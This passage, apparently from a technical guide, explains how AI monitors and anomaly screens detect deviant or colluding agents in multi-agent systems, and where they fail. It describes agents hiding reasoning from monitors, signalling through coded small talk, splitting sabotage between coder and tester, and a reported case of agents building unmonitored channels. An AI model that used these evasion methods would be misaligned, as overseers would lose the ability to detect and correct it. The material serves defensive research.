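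These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many subtle cases the employees and the monitor both missed. The monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, but this is a modest test because employees mostly report what they happen to notice. It is also uncertain how well a model can judge copies of itself, since a scheming model might protect them. OpenAI runs several monitors over each record, including older models, which gives some protection if the models do not share a fault.

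### How far to trust written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI says reinforcement learning teaches them to produce a long chain of thought in which they try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Unlike the agent's actions, this text may show a monitor what the agent plans to do before it does it, and why it did something that could have had an innocent or a harmful purpose.

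How often it does so is hard to measure. The tests on model organisms described earlier include only lies that are visible in the reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning would do very well on them, however much it missed elsewhere. The studies of evaluation awareness also suggest that written reasoning can be incomplete, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. There is therefore good reason to hold an output when the reasoning is incriminating, but much less reason to release one just because the reasoning is clean.

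Training can also make the text less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad plans, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. For this reason, OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use these models' reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects reasoning to become less useful to monitors if the training pressure is strong enough.

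The loss could also come indirectly. If a company fine-tunes its subagents to trigger fewer alarms from a monitor that reads their reasoning, it is in effect grading that reasoning, even if nobody intended to. A safer practice would be to keep the monitor's scores out of training and use them only to hold outputs and investigate what caused them. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually cannot tell whether an earlier developer followed this practice.

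A subagent's reasoning is often unavailable to the monitor. If the subagent returns only its result, the company has to run the monitor where the subagent works or send the reasoning along with the result. Even a complete transcript is of little use against secret collusion, in which agents coordinate through signals that look like ordinary text.

The choice between Anthropic's restricted record and OpenAI's full one therefore depends on what the monitor has to decide. The agent's explanation is mostly a distraction when the monitor is judging whether a user permitted an action, and Anthropic measured the harm it did. But it may be the only evidence of what the agent is trying to achieve. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitor complementary, because a model that hides its reasoning still has to act, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its purpose in what it writes. A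 company can run the two monitors separately and hold a result if either flags it. If one prompt contained everything, a persuasive explanation could lead the monitor to approve an action it would otherwise have flagged.

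## Finding deviant agents from the pattern of communication

The monitors described so far mostly judge one agent's record at a time. In a group, a screen can also compare what the agents write and trace who sent what to whom. Suppose four of the billing system's subagents report that a release needs more work, while the testing subagent keeps reporting that it is ready. None of the testing subagent's messages is incriminating, but a program that compares the five subagents would detect the disagreement. If the planning subagent reverses its assessment right after receiving a message from the testing subagent, the communication graph also shows the probable source of the change.

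Researchers call this approach graph anomaly detection. The screens are small neural networks, so they use little compute compared with the agents they monitor. In one test of a screen called BlindGuard, three rounds of conversation took 0.56 minutes with the screen and 0.53 without it.

### G-Safeguard, step by step

The screen that most later work builds on comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*. It runs at the end of each round of conversation:

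1. A small text model turns what each agent has written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The screen builds the communication graph. Each agent carries its own embedding, and each arrow carries an embedding of the messages sent along it.
3. A graph neural network updates each agent's list using the lists of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. After one update the list reflects the direct senders, and after two it also reflects the agents that wrote to those senders.
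4. The screen scores each agent.
5. It cuts the outgoing arrows of every flagged agent, so that nobody receives that agent's messages in the next round.

Call agent i's list h_i and the messages from agent j to agent i e_ij. One update in step 3 is then

new h_i = COMB(h_i, AGGR{ψ(h_j, e_ij)}).

Here ψ mixes the sender's list with its messages, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB merges the pool with agent i's own list. After the last update, the score is

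p_i = σ(f(h_i)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function f, learned in training, turns the list into a single number, and σ converts that number to a probability. If f returns 2, the estimated probability that the agent is under attack is 0.88, and if it returns −2, the probability is 0.12.

Training requires conversations in which the attackers are labelled. Wang and colleagues generated these with agents built on GPT-4o-mini. In some attacks, they prompted some of the agents to spread wrong answers to multiple-choice or mathematics questions. In others, they planted false notes in an agent's memory or hostile instructions in its tool results.

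They measured attack success as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. These are three of their results, where CSQA is a set of common-sense questions and InjecAgent a set of attacks through tools:

| Model, task and graph | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CSQA, chain | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% |
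| DeepSeek-V3, CSQA, star | 24.68% | 74.37% | 29.06% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, InjecAgent, chain | 5.83% | 20.83% | 29.16% |

In a chain, each agent passes its answer to the next, while in a star all messages go through one central agent. In the first row, the screen returned the group to roughly where it had started. Many of the remaining 27.50% are probably ordinary wrong answers, since 29% of the agents were already wrong or malicious before they received any messages.

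The third row shows that the defence can make attacks more successful. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and tool attacks, the success rate was higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four types of graph tested. G-Safeguard was trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations, and Haiku's may have been different enough to cause errors.

The method carries over to larger groups. A screen trained on groups of eight agents reduced attack success in a group of 65 from 50.77% to 11.54% after three rounds. This is useful because generating labelled conversations for large groups would be expensive.

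Cutting arrows, or edge pruning, is a crude response in a system where each subagent has its own job. If the screen cuts off the testing subagent, the coordinator stops receiving any test reports, true or false. Pruning also doesn't remove what the subagent has already written to shared memory, and a later section covers how to repair that. The graph contains only messages, so a subagent that influences others through files in the repository may go undetected unless the company adds arrows for those files.

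### BlindGuard and training without attackers

Few companies have conversations in which misaligned agents are labelled, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a screen on normal conversations only.

BlindGuard describes each agent by the embedding of its own reply, a weighted average of the embeddings of the agents connected to it, and the average for the whole group. A small neural network combines the three into one vector, z. The group average is meant to catch attackers who agree with their neighbours but disagree with everyone else.

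To learn what a deviant might look like, the screen makes artificial ones by adding noise to the embeddings of some normal agents:

noisy x = x + α × (length of x) × (a random direction).

The researchers set α to 0.8, so the push is 80% as long as the original embedding. Training then makes the z lists of normal agents similar to one another and unlike those of the noisy agents. On CSQA with a random graph, the reported AUC (another name for AUROC) stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 for α from 0.3 to 0.8, but fell to 0.52 with much less noise (α = 0.03) and to 0.63 with much more (α = 10).

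When the screen is in use, agent i gets the score

s_i = −(1/N) × Σ sim(z_i, z_j),

where the sum runs over all N agents, including agent i itself. The similarity, sim, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An agent that resembles most of the group gets a strongly negative score, and the screen flags the agents with the highest scores.

Take five agents, and suppose that agents on the same side have a similarity of 1 and agents on opposite sides a similarity of 0:

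| Group | Each deviant's score | Each honest agent's score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deviant, four honest | −1/5 = −0.2 | −4/5 = −0.8 | The deviant |
| Three like-minded deviants, two honest | −3/5 = −0.6 | −2/5 = −0.4 | The two honest agents |

The formula measures how unusual an agent is in its group. In the second group the honest agents are the unusual ones, so the screen would cut them off and let the deviant agents keep communicating with each other.

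### Evidence from single words

An agent can hide one harmful instruction in a long, otherwise ordinary reply, and a single embedding of the whole reply may barely reflect it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with XG-Guard, which embeds every token as well as the full reply. XG-Guard averages over all agents to find the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each reply and each token lies from that theme. Like BlindGuard, it trains only on normal conversations, learning to match agents to the theme of their own conversation rather than the theme of another.

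Combining the two kinds of evidence turned out to be difficult. XG-Guard first puts both sets of scores on a common scale and then calculates

final score = reply score + C × token score,

where C is the covariance between the two sets of scores. C is positive when both rank the agents in roughly the same order. If they disagree, C turns negative and reverses the token scores, so the screen gives priority to the evidence from whole replies. For tool attacks in a tree-shaped graph, this method reached a reported AUC of 0.996. Without token evidence the figure was 0.907, and with a plain average of the two scores it was only 0.483. Pan and colleagues explain the failure of the plain average by the sensitivity of the token scores, which can pull the calculated theme toward the attackers' own language.

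A person reviewing an alarm can also see which tokens contributed most to it. In published examples, the screen highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlighted punctuation marks, because a token's embedding also reflects the words around it. The highlighting therefore suggests where to look first but doesn't fully explain the alarm.

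### Separating the source from the agents it persuaded

INFA-Guard gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected. It counts an honest agent as infected once the agent's answer changes from right to wrong. To detect this switch, it uses the agent's latest embedding, how that embedding changed since the previous round, and the average of the agent's embeddings over all rounds.

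The screen also uses the shape of the graph. If an agent got a false belief from another agent, at least one agent that writes to it must be an attacker or infected. When the screen predicts an infected agent with no such neighbour, it changes either that prediction to honest or a neighbour's to attacker or infected. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that every infected agent has a malicious neighbour, but they assume that the false belief came from a message. Their formal definition of an infected agent also covers an honest agent that abandons a correct answer through its own reasoning. In that case, the correction could wrongly flag a neighbour.

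INFA-Guard also differs in its response. It replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, and has a language model remove the harmful content from an infected agent's reply, leaving all the arrows in place. In the tests, this response contributed more than any other part of the method. The copy includes the other agent's role, memory and tools, which works when every agent is answering the same question. But if the billing system replaced its testing subagent with a copy of the coding subagent, it would have no subagent to write tests.

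### Predicting what a message will do

The screens above act only after an agent has sent a message, by which time others may have read it or the agent may have leaked a password outside the company. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before delivery. It holds the message, adds it to the recipient's embedding in a simulated copy of the graph, and uses a graph neural network to estimate how the message's influence would spread. Each layer of the network represents roughly one round of conversation. The simulation takes little compute because it doesn't run a language model, but it only approximates how the agents would react.

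As in *LumiMAS*, a second network trained on normal data then tries to reconstruct what it receives, here the simulated state of each agent and of the whole system. The screen flags the message if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, exceeds

median + k × 1.4826 × MAD.

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of normal errors from the median error, and k sets the sensitivity. Suppose five normal conversations gave errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.7. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so with k = 3 the threshold is about 1.44. The threshold is based on medians so that one unusual conversation, like the one with an error of 1.7, hardly moves it. But that conversation is above the threshold, so the screen would hold similar harmless work in future.

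A small pilot study motivated the check on the whole system. After a tool attack on one of six agents, no agent's state had moved by more than 3.00% from normal, but the combined state had moved by 51.78%. This difference may partly come from how the researchers combined the states. If the agents' states largely cancel out when combined, the normal total is small, so a slight shift is a large percentage of it.

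SAIGuard blocks harmful messages that come from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, SAIGuard deletes it and asks the sender to write it again. Shi and colleagues designed this second response for honest senders. A misaligned subagent could answer the request with a subtler version of the message.

### Results from the same test

Pan and colleagues tested three of these screens under one set-up. The following results are for GPT-4o-mini agents connected at random, with three attackers in each group. Attack success is again measured after three rounds:

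| Screen | CSQA: AUC | CSQA: attack success | InjecAgent: AUC | InjecAgent: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.00% | – | 32.38% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.982 | 18.67% | 0.978 | 6.16% |
| BlindGuard | 0.751 | 25.00% | 0.804 | 16.55% |
| XG-Guard | 0.907 | 25.00% | 0.987 | 6.57% |

XG-Guard comes close to G-Safeguard's detection results without any labelled attackers, and on tool attacks it is slightly ahead.

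The AUC figures probably do not have the usual meaning. BlindGuard and XG-Guard both flag exactly three agents in every conversation, and Miao and colleagues write that a fixed number keeps the AUC calculation consistent. Nearly all the published values fit a calculation over groups of eight agents that uses only whether each agent was flagged and ignores its exact score. The AUC would then equal the balanced accuracy used earlier. On that reading, BlindGuard found 69% of the attackers on CSQA and flagged 19% of the honest agents, while XG-Guard found 88% and flagged 7%. Because both methods always flag three agents, each missed attacker also means that an honest agent is removed from the conversation.

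XG-Guard detected attackers better on CSQA, but attack success was 25.00% with either screen. This may be due to chance, but attack success also depends on which agent a screen cuts off. Miao and colleagues describe a conversation in a star-shaped group where BlindGuard missed an attacker at the edge and wrongly flagged the honest agent in the centre. The attacker's message reached the centre, but the mistaken flag kept it from spreading further, so the attack failed. Attack success can therefore be low even when detection is poor.

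Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard in a separate set-up, also with GPT-4o-mini agents connected at random. On CSQA, attack success was 59.3% without a defence, 31.7% with G-Safeguard and 23.3% with INFA-Guard. For tool attacks, the rates were 67.5%, 13.1% and 2.1%. They also tested AgentXposed, the detector that questions suspicious agents, but even when it removed the agents it identified, attack success fell only to 49.0% on CSQA and 50.3% for tool attacks. Like G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard is supervised, so a company would need labels for both attackers and infected agents to train it.

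Labelled examples of past attacks may not cover the next one. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on attacks through prompts, then tested it on attacks through memory, using CSQA questions and agents connected in a chain. Its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.95 in the main experiments, where it had labelled examples of attacked agents. BlindGuard, which is trained without labelled attacks, scored 0.73. A company that cannot predict the kind of misalignment it will face has some reason to prefer unsupervised screens, although they are clearly weaker on known attacks.

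### When being different means being wrong

In all of these experiments, the agents answer the same question and the attackers argue for a wrong answer, so it is easy to equate deviation with misalignment. In the billing system, the searching subagent summarises web pages while the coding subagent writes programs, so their texts differ even when both are honest. Wang and colleagues tested groups whose agents had different roles, and G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy, but the agents in these groups were still answering shared multiple-choice questions.

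BlindGuard's mistakes show that deviation from the other agents is an imperfect sign of misalignment. In one example, agents had to find the probability that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. Some malicious agents stayed on topic and added plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. Their replies resembled the honest ones and could escape detection. BlindGuard could also flag honest agents that formatted their calculation unusually or added an assumption of their own.

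Much of BlindGuard's performance seems to come from simple differences in text. Miao and colleagues tested a simpler version that applies the similarity score to the original embeddings, with no training and no graph. On CSQA with attacks through memory, BlindGuard's AUC was at most 0.05 higher than this simple version's in any of the four graphs. With attacks through prompts, it was 0.12 higher in a chain and 0.20 higher in a star, but 0.03 lower in a random graph. A company could try the simple version first, then check whether the graph improves detection on its own traffic.

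An attacker who knows about the screen can try to blend in. In one test, the malicious agents received both the correct answer and a wrong one, and defended the wrong one while imitating the reasoning for the correct one. BlindGuard's AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.80 to 0.77 in the chain graph and rising slightly in two of the others. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one fixed strategy. An attacker who could query the screen and revise its messages until they passed would be a harder test.

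### When the deviants are the majority

Both unsupervised screens that compare agents within a conversation need most of those agents to be honest. Pan and colleagues state this as an assumption, and the three attackers in the main experiments were a minority. Voting has a similar weakness, and a later section gives exact bounds for it.

As a conversation continues, a minority of attackers can persuade other agents until most of the group is wrong. In the DeepSeek-V3 example above, 74% of the agents were wrong or malicious after three rounds without a defence. If a screen were switched on at that point, the attack would already be the main theme of the conversation. Screens that compare agents with one another therefore have to act in the first round or two, before the attackers have persuaded many others.

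The assumption also fails if the problem lies in a shared component. Suppose all five subagents run on the same language model, and its training gave it an unauthorised objective. They may all pursue that objective, and then none will stand out from the rest. The experiments described here don't test this case, because every attack entered through the prompts, memory or tools of particular agents.

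G-Safeguard and SAIGuard are less exposed to this problem because they use patterns learned in advance, so the honest agents in a corrupted group do not automatically become the outliers. But G-Safeguard needs labelled attacks that resemble the new one, and SAIGuard needs normal conversations that resemble future work. Like *LumiMAS*, SAIGuard would also accept any misbehaviour already present in those conversations.

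### When the number of deviants is unknown

Setting a screen to flag three agents when there are exactly three attackers relies on a number that an operator would not know. Miao and colleagues also tested the screens with only two flags, so that even a perfect ranking would leave one attacker in the conversation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, with agents connected in a random graph, attack success was 41.00% without a defence. With BlindGuard, it rose from 26.67% at three flags to 34.00% at two, and with G-Safeguard, from 19.00% to 26.33%.

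An alternative is to flag agents using a fixed threshold on the score, so that the number of flags can vary. For CSQA with attacks through memory, this did about as well as flagging three agents in chain and tree graphs, but worse in star and random graphs. Attack success in the star was 15.67% with the threshold and 9.33% with three flags, and in the random graph it was 15.00% and 8.67%. The threshold results are probably closer to what an operator would get, provided that the threshold suits the operator's own conversations.

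If there are no attackers, a rule that always flags three agents will silence three honest ones. This did little damage in the tests because any of the agents could answer the question alone. With no attack, the group's majority answer on the CSQA questions for prompt attacks was right 90.0% of the time without BlindGuard and 88.3% to 90.0% with it. But a billing system with five specialised subagents would lose three of them in every round.

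### Why attack success rates cannot be ranked

With several screens on offer, it is tempting to look up each one's attack success rate and choose the lowest. Four of these papers report a result for what looks like the same test, with GPT-4o-mini agents, a random graph, attacks through prompts on CSQA, and three rounds of conversation:

| Results from | No defence | G-Safeguard | The paper's new screen |
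|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 54.23% | 29.37% | G-Safeguard itself |
| Miao and colleagues | 42.00% | 19.00% | BlindGuard: 30.00% |
| Pan and colleagues | 38.00% | 18.67% | XG-Guard: 25.00% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 59.3% | 31.7% | INFA-Guard: 23.3% |

The undefended rate varies by 21 percentage points, and G-Safeguard's result varies by 13. INFA-Guard was ahead of G-Safeguard by more than eight points in the only direct comparison, but comparing G-Safeguard's 18.67% from one paper with INFA-Guard's 23.3% from another would suggest that G-Safeguard was better.

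Experiments that share a label can differ in the questions sampled, the random graphs drawn, the number and position of the attackers, and the wording of the attackers' instructions. Pan and colleagues point out that providers may also update the model without notice. Their set-up closely follows that of Miao and colleagues, yet the two undefended rates differ by four points.

Part of the attack success rate has nothing to do with the screen, so dividing each result by its undefended rate does not solve the problem. In Pan and colleagues' test with a chain of agents, G-Safeguard had a perfect detection score on CSQA, but attack success was still 19.67%. The remaining agents had either made their own mistakes or been misled before the screen acted. Harder questions would lead to more such errors and make a screen look worse, even if it caught every attacker.

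The survey of multi-agent security described at the start found the same problem across the field. To choose between two screens, a company would have to run both on the same recorded conversations from its own system, with the same planted deviants, and compare their recall at the same false-positive rate. It could measure attack success separately to find out how much damage the missed deviants do.

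## Detecting agents that collude in secret

Colluding agents can divide a harmful task so that none of them does anything conspicuous. For example, a coding subagent could plant a flaw in billing software while a testing subagent writes thorough tests for everything except the flawed part. The coding subagent would look careless at worst, and its partner would look diligent. Rose and colleagues simulated a software team with this division of labour. The honest reviewer and deployer caught the flaw in roughly two thirds of runs. In the rest, the reviewer trusted the tests, while the deployer trusted the reviewer.

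Reading agents' messages may not reveal secret collusion. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in a package manager to build unmonitored channels, then used them to coordinate attacks on outsiders. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that hidden signalling between agents can emerge from badly specified rewards and survive paraphrasing. Agents may not need to know their partners in advance. In the experiments of *Who Else Is In?* (2026), they recognised one another through clues in public conversation, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

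A test on the whole group can combine evidence that is too weak to act on for any one agent. If a probe gives two subagents fairly high scores, neither score may justify an alarm, but two honest agents would rarely both score that high. The operator has to choose between two hypotheses:

- H₀: nobody colludes.
- H₁: some unknown subgroup of two or more agents colludes.

A system of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 subgroups of two or more agents, so four agents have 11 and the billing system's five have 26. Rose and colleagues count a subgroup as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take the harmful action. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the action, but checking this means rerunning the conversation without that communication. Under the weaker definition, agents that talk to one another and take the harmful action for a shared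 reason, such as running on the same model, can also count as colluding.

### Scoring every subgroup

HELIOS, the framework that Rose and colleagues developed, gives every agent a probe score and then tests the scores together. It builds on the generalised likelihood-ratio test. For each subgroup G, this test compares how probable the observed scores would be if G colluded with how probable they would be if nobody did, and it keeps the largest ratio:

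Λ = max over G of [p(scores if G colludes) / p(scores if nobody colludes)].

Take four agents with probe scores of 2.1, 1.8, −0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that collusion raises the mean to 1.5, and that the scores are independent. For one agent with score x, the logarithm of the ratio is then

1.5x − 1.5²/2 = 1.5x − 1.125.

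| Agent | Probe score | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.025 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.575 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1.425 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.975 |

A subgroup's score is the sum of its members' log ratios. Agents 1 and 2 together score 3.6, the highest of the 11 subgroups. Adding agent 4 lowers the score to 2.625, and all four agents together score 1.2. Since e^3.6 ≈ 37, the observed scores are about 37 times as probable if agents 1 and 2 collude as they are if no agents do.

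That ratio exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because the test selected the most suspicious subgroup after computing the scores. Any particular pair of honest agents would reach 3.6 only about 0.3% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 11 subgroups reaches it is between 1.5% and 3.5%, so a gate set to allow false alarms on 1% of honest groups would let this group pass. The more agents a system has, the more subgroups can look suspicious by chance, and the higher the threshold has to be.

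Rose and colleagues define this search over subgroups of every size but test only five simpler statistics. "Peak Suspicion" is the highest score in the group, here 2.1. "Deception Split" is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the rest, here 1.95 − (−0.05) = 2.0. They prove that Peak Suspicion is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test when one agent stands out, and that Deception Split is equivalent to one when exactly two of four agents collude. Both proofs assume that the scores are independent, which is unlikely when agents read one another's messages.

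The other three statistics have no such justification. "Activation Alignment" measures how similar the agents' activations are on average. "Sorted Concatenation" lines up the agents' full activations in order of suspicion and passes them to a classifier. The "Asymmetry Probe" is a classifier that uses four summaries of the scores: their variance, range, mean and Deception Split.

### Why no test is best for every group

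Choosing a test is hard because H₁ covers many subgroups and many possible shifts, and a test that suits one case can fail in another. If H₁ specified only one subgroup and one size of shift, the likelihood ratio would have the highest recall of any test at the same false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Take 100 agents, again with independent normal scores, and two simple tests: one adds up all the scores, and the other uses only the highest. With both thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of honest groups, recall is as follows:

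| Colluders | Recall using the total | Recall using the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, mean raised by 5 | 9% | 99% |
| 50 agents, mean raised by 0.6 | 75% | 5% |

Two strong signals barely change the sum of 100 scores, and 50 weak ones barely change the maximum. The same problem arises over time, since some agents collude rarely but leave a strong signal, and others collude constantly but leave a weak one. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is at least as powerful as every other in all such cases, and they think there probably isn't one. An operator can take the largest likelihood ratio over subgroups, as above, or average the ratios over all of them, but neither is guaranteed to be best.

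### NARCBench

To compare the statistics, Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers. The first, Core, provides the training data for the probes. It has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver. In the colluding runs, two agents have instructions to favour the weaker candidate because a donor wants it, and they can plan together beforehand in a private channel. In the control runs, all four agents are honest.

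The second tier, Transfer, tests the same probes on six different kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. The third, Stego, is a blackjack game in which one colluder tracks the remaining cards and signals this information to a partner through casual conversation. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, complaining about the weather meant the remaining cards were unfavourable, and enthusiasm about the table's luck meant they were favourable.

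The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five statistics for each of the four open-weight models:

| Model | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best statistic for each model reaches 0.99 to 1.00 on the hidden-signal task, but an operator would not know in advance which statistic is best. Activation Alignment was the weakest of the five statistics on Transfer for the first three models and the strongest for GPT-OSS-20B. Results also depend on group size. In groups of eight Qwen agents, the best AUROC on Transfer was 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the number of colluders, compared with 0.88 in groups of four.

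The results are less impressive when false positives must be rare. For Llama-3.1-70B on Transfer, the best statistic caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-positive rate. On Stego, Activation Alignment caught every colluding run, but the comparison used only 20 honest games, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%.

The blackjack code was also easier to detect from the text than the results suggest. Claude Sonnet 5, reading only the conversation, identified all 20 colluding games with no false alarms when its prompt described the threat and included examples of coded games. When the examples came instead from the committee task, which the probes were trained on, it caught 11 of 20. Without any guidance, it flagged every game, colluding or not. The probes' advantage on this task is therefore that they don't need examples of the particular kind of collusion.

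A more serious doubt, which Kumar raised about deception probes, is that the probes may have detected the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself. The colluders' instructions were still in their system prompts when the researchers recorded the activations. Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and checked that a probe trained to separate two random sets of honest agents performed at chance. But neither set had an instruction to collude, so this check can't rule out that the probes detected the instruction.

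### Collusion that nobody instructed

If the probes depend on the instruction, they should do worse when agents collude without one. Rose and colleagues tested this in an environment designed by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang, in which two agents review each other's work. A software bug cuts off their messages, so neither agent receives enough information to check the other's work. They approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. On these rounds, the AUROC of the five statistics ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, and three were at chance.

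A language model judged the agents' explanations and found written reasoning about colluding in only 2 of the 229 cases. In the other cases, the agents may have concealed their collusion, or they may simply have approved work they should have questioned. The researchers do not determine which. If many of the cases were poor judgement, a collusion probe should not flag them, and the low AUROC would be a poor measure of the probe's quality.

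A second experiment recreated part of the OpenAI incident, with a message board where an agent could help others break the rules. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but these figures are very uncertain because there were so few cases.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on conversations that Shi, Zhang and Yang had released. The probe performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because these agents discussed their collusion openly. A company should therefore run a text monitor alongside any probe, since agents that collude without being told to may not try to hide it.

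### The vote gives the answer away

Mohsin and Rahman built a larger benchmark to find out what collusion probes detect. They reused the 50 committee scenarios but varied the group size from three to eight and the number of colluders from one to all but one. In their main experiments, run on Qwen3-14B, 412 of 1,000 attempts at collusion succeeded, meaning that every colluder voted for the option it was told to promote. They compared these attempts with 1,900 harmless runs.

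This definition of success causes a problem called outcome leakage. If a monitor scores a run after the vote, the data already contain the result that defines successful collusion. A rule that flags any run with a vote for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without examining the agents. NARCBench's Core tier has the same weakness, since it keeps only runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and scores them after the vote.

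A gate has to act before the decision takes effect, so Mohsin and Rahman also scored each run before the vote and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Under this scoring, the voting rule caught nothing, and the AUROC of two language models reading the conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67. A detector retrained on the new data with the NARCBench recipe caught only 6% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

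### Agents that refuse

The benchmark's most useful addition is a set of agents that refuse to collude. They get the same instruction to collude and the same private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence stating that they have decided not to take part. A monitor that detects the agents' decision should distinguish them from the colluders, but one that detects only the instruction will flag both groups.

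The retrained NARCBench recipe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46, about chance). In its training data, every agent that received the instruction to collude did so and every honest agent lacked it, so the data had no examples of refusers to learn from.

AcMAS, the detector introduced in *When Agents Go Rogue*, has the same problem. It averages the activations of agents known to behave normally, each scaled to length one, into a reference vector μ. It then scores an agent's activations h by

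1 − cos(h, μ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An agent whose activations point in a very different direction gets a high score. Because AcMAS judges each agent separately, it doesn't need a communication graph or fixed rounds of conversation. In the tests of *When Agents Go Rogue*, its F1 score was 0.94 with fixed rounds, compared with 0.72 for graph-based screens, and 0.93 when agents worked at irregular times, compared with 0.38. When it flags an agent, it shifts the agent's activations toward the normal average instead of cutting the agent off.

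The attacks in those tests arrived through prompts and messages, so the attacked agents had read hostile text that normal agents had not. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step, since its code was not public, and tried it on refusers:

| Type of agent | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Refusers | 85% |
| Agents coordinating privately for an honest reason | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

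The detector mostly responds to what an agent has read, so it may be useful to an operator who wants to know whether hostile instructions have reached an agent. But it would give the operator no reason to trust a subagent that received such instructions and ignored them.

### What remains without the instruction

To fix this, Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe whose harmless examples included refusers and other cases that resemble collusion, such as honest private coordination. This "broader probe" separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-positive rate.

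The probe could have reached its AUROC of 1.00 by detecting the sentence about refusing. The researchers therefore deleted the instruction and the private messages, ran the agents' public messages through the model again, and scored the new activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61. It also fell from about 1.00 to 0.75 on a code review task, and to 0.80 and 0.77 with two other models on the committee task. Most of the probe's success had come from the deleted text, though the replications suggest that some signal remains without it. Part of the fall could also have occurred because the deletion left contexts unlike those in the probe's training data.

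To test the decision more directly, the researchers instructed agents to collude and told them that taking part was their choice. By a loose count, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. All had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate the two groups could not rely on the instruction. This "choice probe" still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the deletion.

The experiment with adapters, described earlier, tests the opposite case, a goal that is in the weights and not in any prompt. Agents with the colluding adapter voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, while agents with the honest adapter never did. The next table puts these comparisons together and shows what could explain a high AUROC in each:

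| Groups compared | What the probe may be detecting | AUROC, broader probe | AUROC, choice probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | The sentence about refusing, the goal or the decision | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same groups, instruction and private messages deleted | Only what the agents wrote | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | The decision | 0.86 | 0.98 |
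| Colluding adapter and honest adapter | The goal, the decision or traces of the training replies | 0.995 | 0.928 |

Even comparing free choices does not completely isolate the decision. The researchers inferred each agent's decision from its vote and private messages. An agent that has just agreed to something in private has different text in its context from one that has just refused. The choice probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had coordinated in private, which suggests that the probe partly detects agreement of any kind.

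The adapter result is the strongest evidence that a probe can detect a goal without an instruction. The broader probe still reached 0.991 on public messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the unsupported option. But the test covers only ten scenarios and one pair of adapters.

The choice probe is also still a weak monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, its first version caught 19% of attempts before the vote, and a version trained on more kinds of harmless runs caught 45%. Training on more agents that chose to join did not help. The 45% figure comes from complete runs with the instruction present, while the AUROC of 0.73 compares single agents without it, so the two are not comparable.

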